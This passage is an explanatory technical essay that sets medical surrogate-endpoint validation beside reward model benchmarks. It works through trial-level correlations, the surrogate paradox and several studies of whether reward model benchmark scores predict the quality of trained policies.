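A marker can have a high R² across patients but a low one across trials. Among breast cancer patients who get drugs before surgery, those with no tumour left at surgery live longer than the rest. But *Surrogate endpoints in oncology* (Kemp and Prasad, 2017) cites an analysis of 12 trials in which the trial-level R² was only 0.24, so a drug that clears the tumour in more patients doesn't reliably extend survival. One possible reason is that the patients who respond have cancers with a better outlook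 anyway; another is that patients die of cancer cells that had already spread.

Survival without recurrence is a successful surrogate in colon cancer after surgery. Across 15 trials, the effect of treatment on it predicted the effect on overall survival with an R² of 0.9. Most cancer surrogates predict survival much less well. Kemp and Prasad report a review of 65 pairings of a surrogate with survival, in which 15 had a correlation of at least 0.85 and 34 had one of 0.7 or less. These figures rest on incomplete evidence. In the five analyses that searched thoroughly, researchers could extract data from only 352 of the 684 relevant trials.

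The method also requires many long trials that measure the true endpoint before anyone can justify skipping it, and the result applies only to treatments similar to the ones in those trials.

### How strong must the relationship be?

Even when R² is high, a regulator has to judge whether a particular drug's effect on the surrogate is large enough to imply a real benefit. In 2006 Tomasz Burzykowski and Marc Buyse proposed the surrogate threshold effect for this purpose. It is the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a benefit on the true endpoint with reasonable confidence, usually 95%.

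Suppose past trials show that each unit of improvement in a marker goes with 0.4 extra months of life, and that 95% of new trials should fall within one month of the prediction. A drug that improves the marker by 2 units has a predicted gain of 0.8 months, with a range from a loss of 0.2 months to a gain of 1.8. The threshold is 2.5 units, where the predicted gain is one month and the lower end of the range reaches zero. If the past trials were more scattered, the range would be wider and the threshold higher, perhaps higher than any drug could achieve.

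Kemp and Prasad object that researchers may try many thresholds until one works by chance. This is a fair objection to thresholds found by trial and error. It applies less to Burzykowski and Buyse's threshold, which comes from a single calculation on all the trials, although the result depends on which trials are included.

Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG), which assesses whether new drugs are better than existing ones, has turned these ideas into numerical rules. IQWiG's *Surrogatendpunkte in der Onkologie* (2011) applies them to the correlation R between effects on the surrogate and effects on the true endpoint, not to R²:

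| 95% confidence interval for R | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Lower limit of 0.85 or more | The surrogate is valid |
| Upper limit of 0.7 or less | The surrogate is not valid |
| Anything else | Validity is unclear |

Both definite verdicts also require highly reliable validation studies, based on a systematic search for trials and a narrow enough range of diseases and treatments. When validity is unclear, a company can still rely on the surrogate threshold effect. If the whole 95% confidence interval for its drug's effect on the surrogate lies above the threshold, IQWiG may accept this as proof of benefit. If only the narrower 80% interval does, the result can count at most as an "indication", a weaker grade.

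The rule is much stricter than it looks because it applies to the confidence interval. The four invented trials have a correlation of exactly 0.85, but the standard formula gives a 95% interval from about −0.61 to almost 1, so the result is "unclear". Even with an observed correlation of 0.95, it takes about 15 trials for the lower limit to reach 0.85.

IQWiG acknowledged that no cut-off is generally accepted and that various authors favour 0.9. It also tested its approach on 21 publications about surrogates in colon and breast cancer and found that none consistently met the quality criteria. Two of them reported high correlations for recurrence-free survival in early colon cancer, but IQWiG judged both studies unreliable and so did not count the surrogate as proven. Kemp and Prasad call the same surrogate well validated. Both sides accept that the correlation was high but disagree about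 how far to trust the studies.

IQWiG's current *General Methods* (2025) asks for a high correlation both across patients and across trials, but its section on surrogates gives no numbers. IQWiG bases its judgement mainly on the correlation across trials because its conclusions are about groups of patients. The trials must also involve comparable treatments, such as drugs that work in a similar way.

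Drug companies regard the standard as close to unreachable for a new drug. *Evaluation of surrogate validation approaches accepted in German health technology assessment* (Buch and Schönstein, 2025) simulated a surrogate with a true correlation of 0.85 and five trials of 1,000 patients each. When the drug cut the risks of progression and of death by 30%, the threshold method gave proof only about 40% of the time, and the correlation method did worse. Buch and Schönstein work for Boehringer Ingelheim, which would benefit from a looser rule, but their result agrees with the arithmetic above. Germany has made some exceptions. *Acceptance of surrogate endpoints in oncology within early benefit assessment in Germany* (Striebinger and Dintsios) found 34 cases between 2011 and April 2026 in which a cancer surrogate helped a drug earn a finding of added benefit. In 27 of them, the surrogate was survival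 without a recurrence or a similar event.

### The surrogate paradox

Hua Chen, Zhi Geng and Jinzhu Jia (2007) showed in *Criteria for surrogate end points* that a surrogate could satisfy several of the formal criteria then in use and still wrongly predict the direction of a treatment's effect. They named this the surrogate paradox. A treatment can improve the surrogate, and improving the surrogate can help patients, while the treatment harms them overall.

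The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele later described three routes to it, which *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* presents as questions to ask about any proposed surrogate:

- Could the treatment harm patients directly, without going through the surrogate? Torcetrapib may have done so.
- Could something else cause both the surrogate and the outcome, so that they are associated without one affecting the other? HDL cholesterol seems to be a case of this.
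- Could the treatment change the surrogate in different people from those for whom the surrogate matters?

The last route is the least obvious because it requires neither a side effect nor a misleading correlation. For example, a treatment might raise a marker by one unit in 80 of 100 patients, but the marker has no effect on their survival. In the other 20, the treatment lowers the marker by one unit, and each unit of the marker adds a year of life.

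Average change in the marker: (80 × 1 − 20 × 1) / 100 = +0.6 units

Average change in survival: (80 × 0 − 20 × 1) / 100 = −0.2 years

Raising the marker by one unit in everyone would add 20 years of life among 100 people, an average of 0.2 years each. A researcher who knew this average and that the treatment raises the marker by an average of 0.6 units would multiply the two and predict a gain of 0.12 years per patient. The treatment actually shortens patients' lives by an average of 0.2 years.

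The same thing can happen when a developer swaps one reward model for another. A benchmark might have 80 easy prompts and 20 hard ones, with five pairs of answers to rank for each prompt. The new reward model ranks one more pair correctly on every easy prompt and one fewer on every hard prompt. It gains 80 pairs and loses 20, so its accuracy over the 500 pairs rises by 12 percentage points. The starting policy already answers the easy prompts well, and training with either reward model doesn't change that. On the hard prompts, the policy learns from the reward model's rankings, and each lost pair lowers the quality of the answer by one point. Average quality over the 100 prompts therefore falls by 0.2 points, even though the benchmark labels are all correct and the new reward model is more accurate overall.

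Comparing many trials might reveal this kind of failure. If every drug in a class affected the two groups of patients in the same 80/20 pattern and differed only in strength, drugs with larger effects on the marker would do proportionally more harm. The trial-level R² would be 1, but the slope would be negative. R² doesn't show the slope's sign, so anyone who uses it also has to check the slope.

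In 2002, Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin had tried to base validity on what would happen to the same patient with and without the treatment. One of their requirements, which *Informed decision‐making* calls causal necessity, is that the treatment can affect the true endpoint only if it affects the surrogate. The 80/20 example meets this requirement because the treatment shortens life only in people whose marker it changes. Causal necessity alone therefore doesn't prevent the paradox.

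Criteria of this kind are also very hard to check, because no patient both takes and doesn't take the drug. Margueritte and colleagues note that even infinitely many randomized trials would not reveal how a treatment's effects on the surrogate and on the outcome are related in individual patients. Developers of language models, by contrast, can train two copies of one starting policy with two reward models and give both copies the same prompts. Apart from random variation between runs, they can then see for which prompts each reward model led to better or worse responses.

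### Four levels of validity

The distinction between patients and trials has recently reached software testing. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, considers teams that build products on language models and want to know whether a better score on an offline test justifies releasing a change without an experiment on users. Schultzberg, a researcher at Spotify, separates four claims that people make when they call a test valid. Reward model benchmarks have a counterpart for each:

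| Level | Unit | Typical evidence | Counterpart for reward models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output-level | One answer | An automatic judge agrees with people | Benchmark accuracy |
| Cross-system | One language model | A benchmark ranks models as people do | PPE's comparison of a reward model's ranking of 20 language models with the voters' ranking |
| Unit-level | One user in one trial | Surrogate and outcome for the same user | Accuracy on a prompt accounts for the swap's whole effect on the policy's answer to that prompt |
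| Trial-level | One intervention | Changes in surrogate and outcome across many interventions | "Higher score, better policy" |

Benchmark accuracy is therefore output-level evidence about individual existing answers. The claim that a higher score leads to a better policy is about the trial level, where each swap of reward models is one data point. Unit-level evidence is unavailable when the benchmark and the policy's final tests use different prompts, as with RewardBench 2.

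Schultzberg proves that unit-level and trial-level surrogacy are logically independent, so strong evidence at one level need not count as evidence at the next. Two small examples show how either kind of surrogacy can hold completely while the other fails.

Suppose that in every trial the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate, with no hidden common causes, so Prentice's conditions hold. In half of the trials, raising the surrogate by one unit raises the outcome by one unit, and in the other half it lowers the outcome by one unit, perhaps because the trials enrolled different kinds of patients. If treatments are also equally likely to raise or lower the surrogate in either kind of patient, then learning that a new treatment raises the surrogate leaves the chance that it helps at one half.

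Conversely, suppose each treatment changes the surrogate and the outcome by the same amount but through separate mechanisms, and the surrogate and outcome are otherwise unrelated. Treated patients will then have different outcomes from untreated patients with the same surrogate value, so the independence condition fails in every trial. However, a treatment's effect on the surrogate still perfectly predicts its effect on the outcome.

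The second example means that a reward model benchmark could be useful without measuring whatever makes policies better. It might work because developers who are careful with their data produce reward models that both score well and train good policies. But this relationship could disappear once developers train directly for the benchmark, since they could then raise the score without taking the same care.

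Schultzberg also tried the trial-level check on 183 experiments in which the website Upworthy showed readers different headlines for the same article. A language model rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get. Changes in the rating predicted almost none of the variation in changes in clicks (R² = 0.023 after correcting for measurement noise). This isn't surprising, because clarity and clicks are different things, but confirming that people agreed with the model about clarity would not have revealed how poorly the ratings predicted clicks.

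A trial-level result depends on which interventions go into it. Schultzberg constructs two classes of changes with no relationship between test score and outcome within either class, and shows that pooling them raises R² to 0.81. This can happen if one class has both higher scores and better outcomes on average. IQWiG's requirement that treatments be comparable guards against the same mistake. Similarly, a correlation across old and new generations of reward models may not help a developer choose between two new ones.

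### The cost of choosing by the surrogate

A correlation doesn't tell a doctor how much patients lose when the surrogate guides treatment. Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Surrogates in Individualized Treatment Rules*, measure that loss directly. They imagine one rule that assigns treatment to each patient so as to maximize the surrogate, and another that does so to maximize the true outcome:

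surrogate regret = average outcome under the outcome-based rule − average outcome under the surrogate-based rule

This is the closest medical counterpart of policy regret, the quality lost by optimizing a policy against an imperfect reward model instead of the true reward. A treatment rule chooses a treatment based on a patient's characteristics, as a policy chooses an answer based on a prompt. But a treatment rule usually has only two options, while a policy can choose among an enormous number of answers.

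In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, the regret is large despite a high correlation. Half of the patients have a trait that raises both the surrogate and the outcome by 10 units. The treatment raises the surrogate by 1 and lowers the outcome by 1 in every patient. With ordinary random variation added, the correlation between surrogate and outcome across patients is 0.94, because the trait accounts for most of the variation in both. A doctor who relies on the surrogate treats everyone, when treating no one would give better outcomes, so the regret is one unit per patient.

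Regret also depends on which choices are available. In the 80/20 example, a doctor who could tell the two groups apart and followed the marker would treat the 80 and not the 20. Nobody would lose any years of life, so the regret would be zero. If the doctor has to treat everyone or no one, following the marker means treating everyone, and the regret is 0.2 years per patient. Developers who use one reward model for all prompts are in the same position as this second doctor.

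Following a surrogate can also lead to regret when resources are limited. Suppose a treatment helps everyone on both measures. In half of the patients it raises the surrogate by 2 and the outcome by 2, and in the other half it raises the surrogate by 3 but the outcome by only 1. If there is only enough medicine for half of the patients, a doctor who chooses patients by the surrogate treats those who benefit less. The average gain in the outcome over all patients is then 0.5, compared with 0.75 for choosing at random and 1 for choosing by the outcome. A developer who can train against only one of several promising reward models faces a similar problem. Even if all of them would improve on the current one, choosing the top scorer is a good strategy only if the benchmark also ranks them correctly.

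## Do benchmark scores predict how trained policies turn out?

Since 2024, several research groups have tested whether reward models with higher benchmark scores produce better policies. Each group optimized one starting policy separately against several reward models, then compared the resulting policies' performance with the reward models' benchmark scores.

Some groups trained the policy with PPO or DPO, and others used best-of-N sampling. In the two studies that tried both best-of-N and PPO on general benchmarks, the scores predicted the best-of-N results better than the PPO results.

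### Ten reward models with deliberate errors

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) used a gold reward model to score policies' answers, because people can't score them all. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on about 105,000 preference pairs from public datasets, reversing a different share of the labels for each. Each reward model served as the gold model once, with the other nine as imperfect substitutes, which gave 90 combinations. They measured a substitute's accuracy by how often it agreed with the gold model on RewardBench's pairs of answers.

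Wen and colleagues optimized the same starting Llama model against each reward model on 2,733 RewardBench prompts, once by best-of-N sampling with N = 1,280 and once by PPO without a KL penalty. Both methods optimize heavily against the reward models. Choosing from 1,280 answers allows a KL divergence from the starting policy of up to about 6.2, compared with 1.8 for 16 answers.

Policy regret is hard to compute exactly, because nobody knows the best possible policy at a given KL divergence. Wen and colleagues estimated it with what they call the normalised drop ratio. Write J for a policy's average score under the gold reward model:

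normalised drop ratio = (J(policy from the substitute) − J(starting policy)) / (J(policy from the gold model) − J(starting policy))

Suppose the starting policy averages 2.0, optimizing against the gold model raises this to 5.0, and optimizing against a substitute raises it to 3.5. The ratio is 1.5 / 3.0, or 0.5, so the substitute produced half the gold model's gain. Despite the name, a higher ratio is better. Zero means no gain, and a negative ratio means the policy got worse.

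Accuracy and this ratio had a Spearman correlation of 0.75 under best-of-N sampling and 0.61 under PPO. (Spearman's correlation compares two rankings, and is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.) Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak. That seems harsh for 0.75, but their plots show reward models of nearly equal accuracy producing very different shares of the gain.

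A developer cares most about the top of the ranking. For each gold model, Wen and colleagues took the most accurate substitute, ranked its policy among the nine, and averaged the reciprocals of those ranks (1 for first, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third). The average was 0.63 for best-of-N and 0.52 for PPO, whereas picking at random would give about 0.31. Choosing by accuracy was much better than guessing, but it often missed the best policy.

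The PPO correlation of 0.61 is uncertain. In an appendix, Wen and colleagues repeated the comparison with the same reward models and several KL penalties. Without a penalty, the Spearman correlation was only 0.48, and they don't explain the difference. It rose to 0.67 with a penalty of 0.05 and was 0.63 at 0.10. As the penalty increased from 0 to 0.10, the average reciprocal place fell from 0.52 to 0.38. A penalty therefore made the overall ranking more predictable, but it also made the most accurate reward model less likely to produce the best policy.

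Wen and colleagues also checked whether a reward model's accuracy on one kind of prompt predicts results on that kind. For mathematics, the correlation was 0.61 under best-of-N but only 0.15 under PPO. They suggest that different kinds of prompt influence each other during PPO because every update changes the whole policy.

Reversed labels are an artificial kind of error. The ten reward models share a base model and training prompts and differ mainly in how much noise was in their training data, and more noise plausibly lowers both accuracy and policy quality. This is a little like validating a blood marker on ten doses of one drug. Wen and colleagues also ran two variations, both with best-of-N, in which the differences between reward models were closer to those between real ones. In one, they used base models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and the same training data. In the other, they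 varied how much of the data each reward model was trained on, and accuracy predicted the results much less well. They also used public reward models to choose the best of 32 answers. The answers chosen by models with higher RewardBench scores tended to get better marks on MT-Bench, though the marks again varied a good deal between models of similar accuracy.

### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

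Frick and colleagues trained policies with nine public reward models and asked people to judge the policies. They chose popular reward models with high RewardBench scores, which they expected to be the hardest to tell apart, and stopped at nine because of the cost. The reward models ranged from 7 billion to 340 billion parameters.

The starting policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and every reward model scored all 128,000 answers. For each prompt, each reward model's highest-scoring answer became the chosen one, and the answer at a randomly drawn rank became the rejected one. Frick and colleagues used the same random draws for all nine reward models. They then trained one copy of the policy by DPO on each reward model's pairs, so the nine copies differed only in the answers that made up those pairs.

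The nine policies and three unmodified Llama models went on Chatbot Arena in September 2024 and received 12,190 votes in six days. The table compares the policies' Arena scores with the reward models' accuracy on the correctness part of PPE.

| Reward model | PPE correctness | Arena score of the policy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 69% | 1216 | 1206–1226 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 62% | 1209 | 1199–1219 |
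| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 60% | 1204 | 1194–1212 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 64% | 1200 | 1191–1209 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 61% | 1189 | 1181–1198 |
| None (starting policy) | – | 1178 | 1168–1187 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 61% | 1176 | 1166–1185 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56% | 1173 | 1163–1182 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 63% | 1173 | 1163–1182 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 61% | 1172 | 1163–1180 |

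Arena scores work like chess ratings, so the best policy, which leads the starting policy by 38 points, would win about 55% of votes between the two.

Four of the nine policies scored between 1172 and 1176, slightly below the starting policy's 1178. The intervals overlap, so the votes don't show that training made these policies worse, but they give no sign that it helped either. The four reward models used to train them all performed strongly on RewardBench, and one was by far the largest in the experiment.

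A reward model that scores higher on a benchmark can produce a worse policy. The larger of the two InternLM2 reward models is 3 points more accurate on correctness, but its policy scored 31 points lower in the Arena, and the two policies' Arena intervals don't overlap.

Frick and colleagues report a 77% correlation between PPE and the Arena results. Accuracy on the human votes predicted those results best, while the correctness scores in the table had a weaker correlation of about 0.6. How closely a reward model's ranking of 20 existing language models matched the voters' ranking had almost no relationship with the quality of the policy trained with it.

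Among these nine reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse policies. RewardBench would therefore not have helped a developer choose among the leading reward models of 2024, and the developer might have chosen a worse one because of it. The result doesn't show that a bad RewardBench score is a good sign, because Frick and colleagues had picked only high scorers.

The comparison favours PPE because its human preference part comes from the same website as the votes on the policies and 7,000 of the 8,000 training prompts. Predicting those votes from other people's preferences would have been harder. Frick and several co-authors had also built the two Athene models, which had the highest accuracy of the nine on the preference part and produced the two best policies. The figure may be lower than 77% for a developer whose users don't resemble Arena visitors, though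 none of this makes the 77% wrong.

DPO is also an easy test of a reward model, because the reward model only sorts answers that the starting policy has already written and never scores what the policy writes later in training. Frick and colleagues acknowledge that PPO might require different properties in a reward model.

### Selecting answers and training on them

Malik and colleagues ran both kinds of experiment on one starting policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, a version of Ai2's Tulu 3 from before its preference training.

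For best-of-N sampling, each of the 113 reward models chose among the policy's 16 answers to every prompt from seven tests of mathematics, coding, reasoning, factual knowledge, instruction following and chat. The reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2 correlated with their average scores on the seven tests (Pearson correlation 0.87). Factuality was the best single predictor among the benchmark's domains, and mathematics predicted results in mathematics and coding especially well.

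Malik and colleagues deliberately chose a fairly weak policy. When they tried stronger ones, more of the 16 answers were already correct, so it mattered less which answer a reward model picked. The correlation of 0.87 therefore comes from a setting where a good reward model can make a large difference.

The researchers ran PPO with 17 reward models they had trained themselves and averaged each policy's results over nine tests. The starting policy averaged 54.1.

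| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 average | Average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built from Tulu, with Tulu preference data | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| The same, but deliberately poor | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Built from Tulu, with only Skywork preference data | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

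The first row shows a plateau, where the policies all scored near 60 although their reward models' RewardBench 2 scores spanned almost 19 points. The best of these policies came from a reward model that scored 55.5, and the reward model that scored 49.8 produced a better policy than the one that scored 68.5. The best and worst policies on the plateau differed by only 1.2 points. Much of that gap may be chance, because two of the nine reward models had the same base model, data and training settings, yet their policies differed by 0.8 points.

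Low scores were more informative. Malik and colleagues made the three poor reward models by training on reversed preferences. The worst scored 6.1%, below the 25% expected from guessing, and running PPO with it lowered the policy's score from 54.1 to 38.0. A developer could use RewardBench 2 to rule out reward models like these.

Two features of the experiment may have contributed to the plateau. Malik and colleagues tried various settings for each reward model and reported the best checkpoint, a copy of the policy saved during training. If a policy improved and then deteriorated, the table shows its score from before it deteriorated. The plateau is also close to the 60.3 that Ai2's DPO version of Tulu 3 scored on the same tests after training on the same preference data. Perhaps this starting policy could not score much higher with that data, whatever the reward model.

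An earlier sign of the plateau came from *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), by Hamish Ivison and others, which Malik and colleagues cite. It found that reward models with different benchmark accuracy performed about equally well in PPO. It also compared PPO with DPO on identical data. On average, PPO scored 1.3 points higher in reasoning, 2.9 higher in coding and 2.3 higher in safety, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness. A developer could therefore gain more by changing the algorithm than by replacing the lowest-scoring reward model on the plateau with the highest-scoring one.

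### When reward model and policy don't match

Of the 17 reward models, the three built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest RewardBench 2 scores and did best at picking among the Tulu policy's 16 answers. But when Malik and colleagues used them to train that policy with PPO, the results were among the worst.

The fairest comparison is between three reward models that were trained on the same combined preference data with the same settings and differ only in the model they started from. One started from Tulu 3 8B SFT and two from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

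| Starting point of the reward model | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 average | Average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 68.0 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (first) | 72.6 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (second) | 72.1 | 55.7 | 55.8 |

Replacing the Tulu reward model with the first Llama one raised the benchmark score by 4.6 points and the best-of-16 average by 2.6, but lowered the PPO result by 5.9, almost to the starting policy's 54.1. The policies trained with the two Llama reward models differ by 1.3 points, so a loss this large is unlikely to be due to chance. Malik and colleagues repeated the runs with a smaller KL penalty and found the same gap.

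Malik and colleagues attribute the loss to a difference in lineage, the chain of models from which a reward model or policy descends. The difference here is small, since Tulu 3 8B SFT and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, and differ only in their later training. The match does not have to be exact, however. Two of the nine reward models on the plateau started from the final version of Tulu 3, which Ai2 developed from the SFT version, and the policies trained with them scored 59.8 and 59.9.

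A mismatch in training prompts seemed to matter too, though less. The two reward models trained only on Skywork's preference data produced policies that scored 57.0 and 58.5. Malik and colleagues point out that the PPO prompts came from Tulu's data, so these reward models had learned from a different mixture of prompts. But the Skywork data also has different answers and labels, and fewer than a third as many pairs as Tulu's, so the experiment can't separate these effects. Adding the Tulu data to the Skywork data returned the scores to the plateau.

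The mismatched reward models make RewardBench 2 a poor guide to the overall ranking after PPO. In the published scores for all 17 reward models, RewardBench 2 has a Spearman correlation of 0.79 with the best-of-16 average but −0.04 with the PPO average. The Pearson correlation with the PPO average is 0.72, but it falls to 0.21 without the single worst reward model.

A developer who chose the reward model with the highest benchmark score of the 17 would get a policy scoring 54.5. The best available policy scored 60.7, so the regret is 6.2 points. Choosing at random would have given 57.1 on average. Malik and colleagues did not assemble the 17 as a fair sample of what developers choose from, and a set with fewer mismatched models would make the benchmark look better. But developers often download a high-scoring reward model that someone else built from a different language model.

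Other benchmarks would have led to the same mistake. The three Llama-based reward models scored between 88.6 and 89.3 on the original RewardBench, while the nine on the plateau scored between 76.2 and 85.9. The Llama-based models also had the three highest scores on PPE's correctness part. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy on such benchmarks is "a prerequisite for strong training with RLHF", but "not sufficient". Their results support the second claim more strongly. Very inaccurate reward models did train bad policies, but a reward model that got only half of the items right did as well as any.

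### Experiments from 2026

In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested reward models that write out their reasons before choosing between two answers. They trained Qwen3-8B with PPO, rewarding it when the reward model preferred its answer to a fixed reference answer and penalizing it otherwise. They averaged its scores on eight tests of mathematics, science, coding, instruction following and conversation.

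Their first comparison involved two reward models with nearly identical benchmark scores:

| Benchmark | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| RewardBench 2 (as pairs) | 87.9% | 88.5% |
| PPE, human preference | 65.2% | 65.1% |

The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on the eight tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B improved less and then deteriorated. Someone watching only the reward curves would have thought both runs were going well.

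Across the seven reward models that Lai and colleagues used, accuracy correlated with the policies' average results at 0.37 for HelpSteer3, 0.38 for RewardBench 2 and 0.22 for the preference part of PPE. RRM-32B accounts for much of the weakness. Without it, the correlations calculated from the published scores are 0.81, 0.66 and 0.65. But excluding it would overstate how well the benchmarks predict results, because developers test reward models beforehand partly to avoid training runs like the one with RRM-32B.

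A milder reversal occurred among the six. Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to choose the answer labelled better, which raised its accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 82.7% to 89.2%. But the policy trained with the improved reward model averaged 57.6, compared with 58.1 for the one trained with the original. It did better in conversation and worse in mathematics, so the direction of the effect depends partly on which tests go into the average. A developer building a chatbot might still prefer this policy.

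*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can recognize what a particular user wants. Both answers in each pair are of good general quality, but only one meets that user's wishes. Ma and colleagues used six reward models on a very small policy (half a billion parameters) and had a language model grade its answers against each user's criteria. The Spearman correlation between benchmark scores and the policy's graded results was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. For two older personalized test sets, the correlations were between 0.03 and 0.14. Ma and colleagues describe their benchmark as a faithful predictor of how a reward model will steer a policy, which is hard to reconcile with a correlation of 0.26 over six models.

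Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, ran similar experiments on Llama, OLMo and Qwen policies with 1 to 3 billion parameters. They adjusted accuracy for how much each mistake should affect training. The adjusted measures usually predicted the trained policy's performance better than plain accuracy, but Shang and colleagues report that the correlation could still be weak.

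### How the experiments compare

| Experiment | Reward models | Optimizer | Outcome measure | Correlation with benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 10, each also used as gold | Best-of-1,280 | Share of the gold model's gain | 0.75 (Spearman) |
| Wen and colleagues | The same 10 | PPO | Share of the gold model's gain | 0.61 (Spearman); 0.48 in the appendix |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | DPO | 12,190 human votes | 0.77 for PPE (Pearson); negative for RewardBench |
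| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best-of-16 | Seven automatic tests | 0.87 (Pearson) |
| Malik and colleagues | 17 | PPO | Nine automatic tests | 0.72 (Pearson) and −0.04 (Spearman), from the published scores |
| Lai and colleagues | 7 | PPO | Eight automatic tests | 0.22 to 0.38 (Pearson) |
| Ma and colleagues | 6 | Best-of-16 | Language model applying each user's criteria | 0.26 (Spearman) |
| Ma and colleagues | The same 6 | PPO | Language model applying each user's criteria | 0.37 (Spearman) |

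The correlations aren't strictly comparable because the outcome measures and sets of reward models differ so much, so it is safer to compare rows from the same study. Wen and colleagues and Malik and colleagues both found that accuracy predicted best-of-N results better than PPO results, with the same reward models and starting policy. Ma and colleagues found the opposite, but they tested only six reward models, so the difference between correlations of 0.26 and 0.37 means little.

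The choice of reward models also matters. The 113 that Malik and colleagues used for best-of-N had a wide range of scores, and telling good reward models from bad ones is easier than ranking good ones. Frick and colleagues started with strong reward models, and RewardBench failed to rank them. Most developers face a task closer to ranking good reward models, since they wouldn't consider one that does worse than guessing.

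Much of this evidence comes from small models that are now old. Wen and colleagues and Frick and colleagues used 8-billion-parameter Llama models from 2024. Malik and colleagues' lineage result rests on one starting policy, Tulu 3 8B, which also dates from 2024. Lai and colleagues used Qwen3-8B, which is newer but no larger. They found that accuracy is a poor guide under PPO with this policy, but they did not test for a plateau or a lineage effect.

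Some developers now use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) describes a GRPO run with eight answers per prompt and 90 training steps against a reward model that writes out its reasons. Like best-of-N sampling, GRPO depends on how a reward model scores the policy's own answers relative to one another. But GRPO changes the policy's weights, as PPO does, so the best-of-N correlations are a doubtful guide to how well a benchmark score predicts the results of GRPO.

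## How much weight can the measured correlations bear?

Most of these experiments involved ten reward models or fewer, so a different set might have given quite different correlations. A medical statistician judging a surrogate would first estimate how much the correlations would vary from one set to another.

### How uncertain the correlations are

The usual tool is a formula from the statistician Ronald Fisher. A correlation can't exceed 1, so the uncertainty around a high one is lopsided, with more room below than above. Fisher's formula converts the correlation r to a scale without that limit:

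z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

On Fisher's z scale, the standard error of a correlation is about 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of reward models. Frick and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.77 from nine reward models, so z is 1.02 and the standard error is 0.41. Going 1.96 standard errors either way and converting back gives a 95% interval from 0.22 to 0.95, so the true correlation could be nearly perfect or too weak to be much use.

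| Experiment | Reward models | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues, best-of-16 | 113 | 0.87 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
| Frick and colleagues, DPO | 9 | 0.77 | 0.22 to 0.95 |
| Malik and colleagues, PPO | 17 | 0.72 | 0.37 to 0.89 |
| The same, without the worst reward model | 16 | 0.21 | −0.32 to 0.64 |
| Lai and colleagues, PPO (RewardBench 2) | 7 | 0.38 | −0.52 to 0.88 |

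IQWiG, the German drug assessor, considers a surrogate valid only if the lower limit of the correlation's 95% confidence interval is at least 0.85. None of these correlations meets that threshold. If the observed correlation stayed at 0.87, about 650 reward models would be needed to raise the lower limit to 0.85. With only nine reward models, the observed correlation would have to be about 0.97.

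This standard is probably stricter than a developer needs. Kemp and Prasad call IQWiG's cut-offs arbitrary, and a wrong choice of reward model usually wastes a training run, whereas a wrong decision about a drug can lead to deaths. A less strict review that they cite classified cancer surrogates by the correlation alone. Under its criteria, 0.87 would count as high and 0.77 as medium.

The PPO correlation of 0.72 is less trustworthy than its confidence interval suggests. Fisher's formula assumes roughly normal data, and one very bad reward model accounts for most of this correlation. Without that model, the interval's upper limit drops to 0.64, low enough for IQWiG to call the surrogate invalid. Because the verdict depends on one reward model, it is weak evidence for or against the surrogate.

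Even the interval for the 113 reward models is too narrow, because the formula treats them as independent. Many share a base model or training data, and some are near copies. Malik and colleagues trained 120 of their own from a few families of language models and two preference datasets, often changing only the learning rate or the number of passes through the data. Nobody has estimated how many independent reward models would hold as much information as the 113, but if the number were 30, for example, the interval would widen to between 0.74 and 0.94. The nine reward models in Frick and colleagues' experiment are not fully independent either, since they include two Athene models, two from InternLM and two from Skywork.

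Frick and colleagues also compared dozens of combinations of metric and prompt category with the same nine Arena scores, and highlighted those that correlated best. Picking the highest of many correlations exaggerates how strong the relationship is. If 20 independent metrics had no true connection with the nine scores, the highest correlation would typically be about 0.6. Their metrics overlap a great deal, so the exaggeration is probably smaller than that. The best metric, accuracy on human votes, is also the one most people would have picked in advance.

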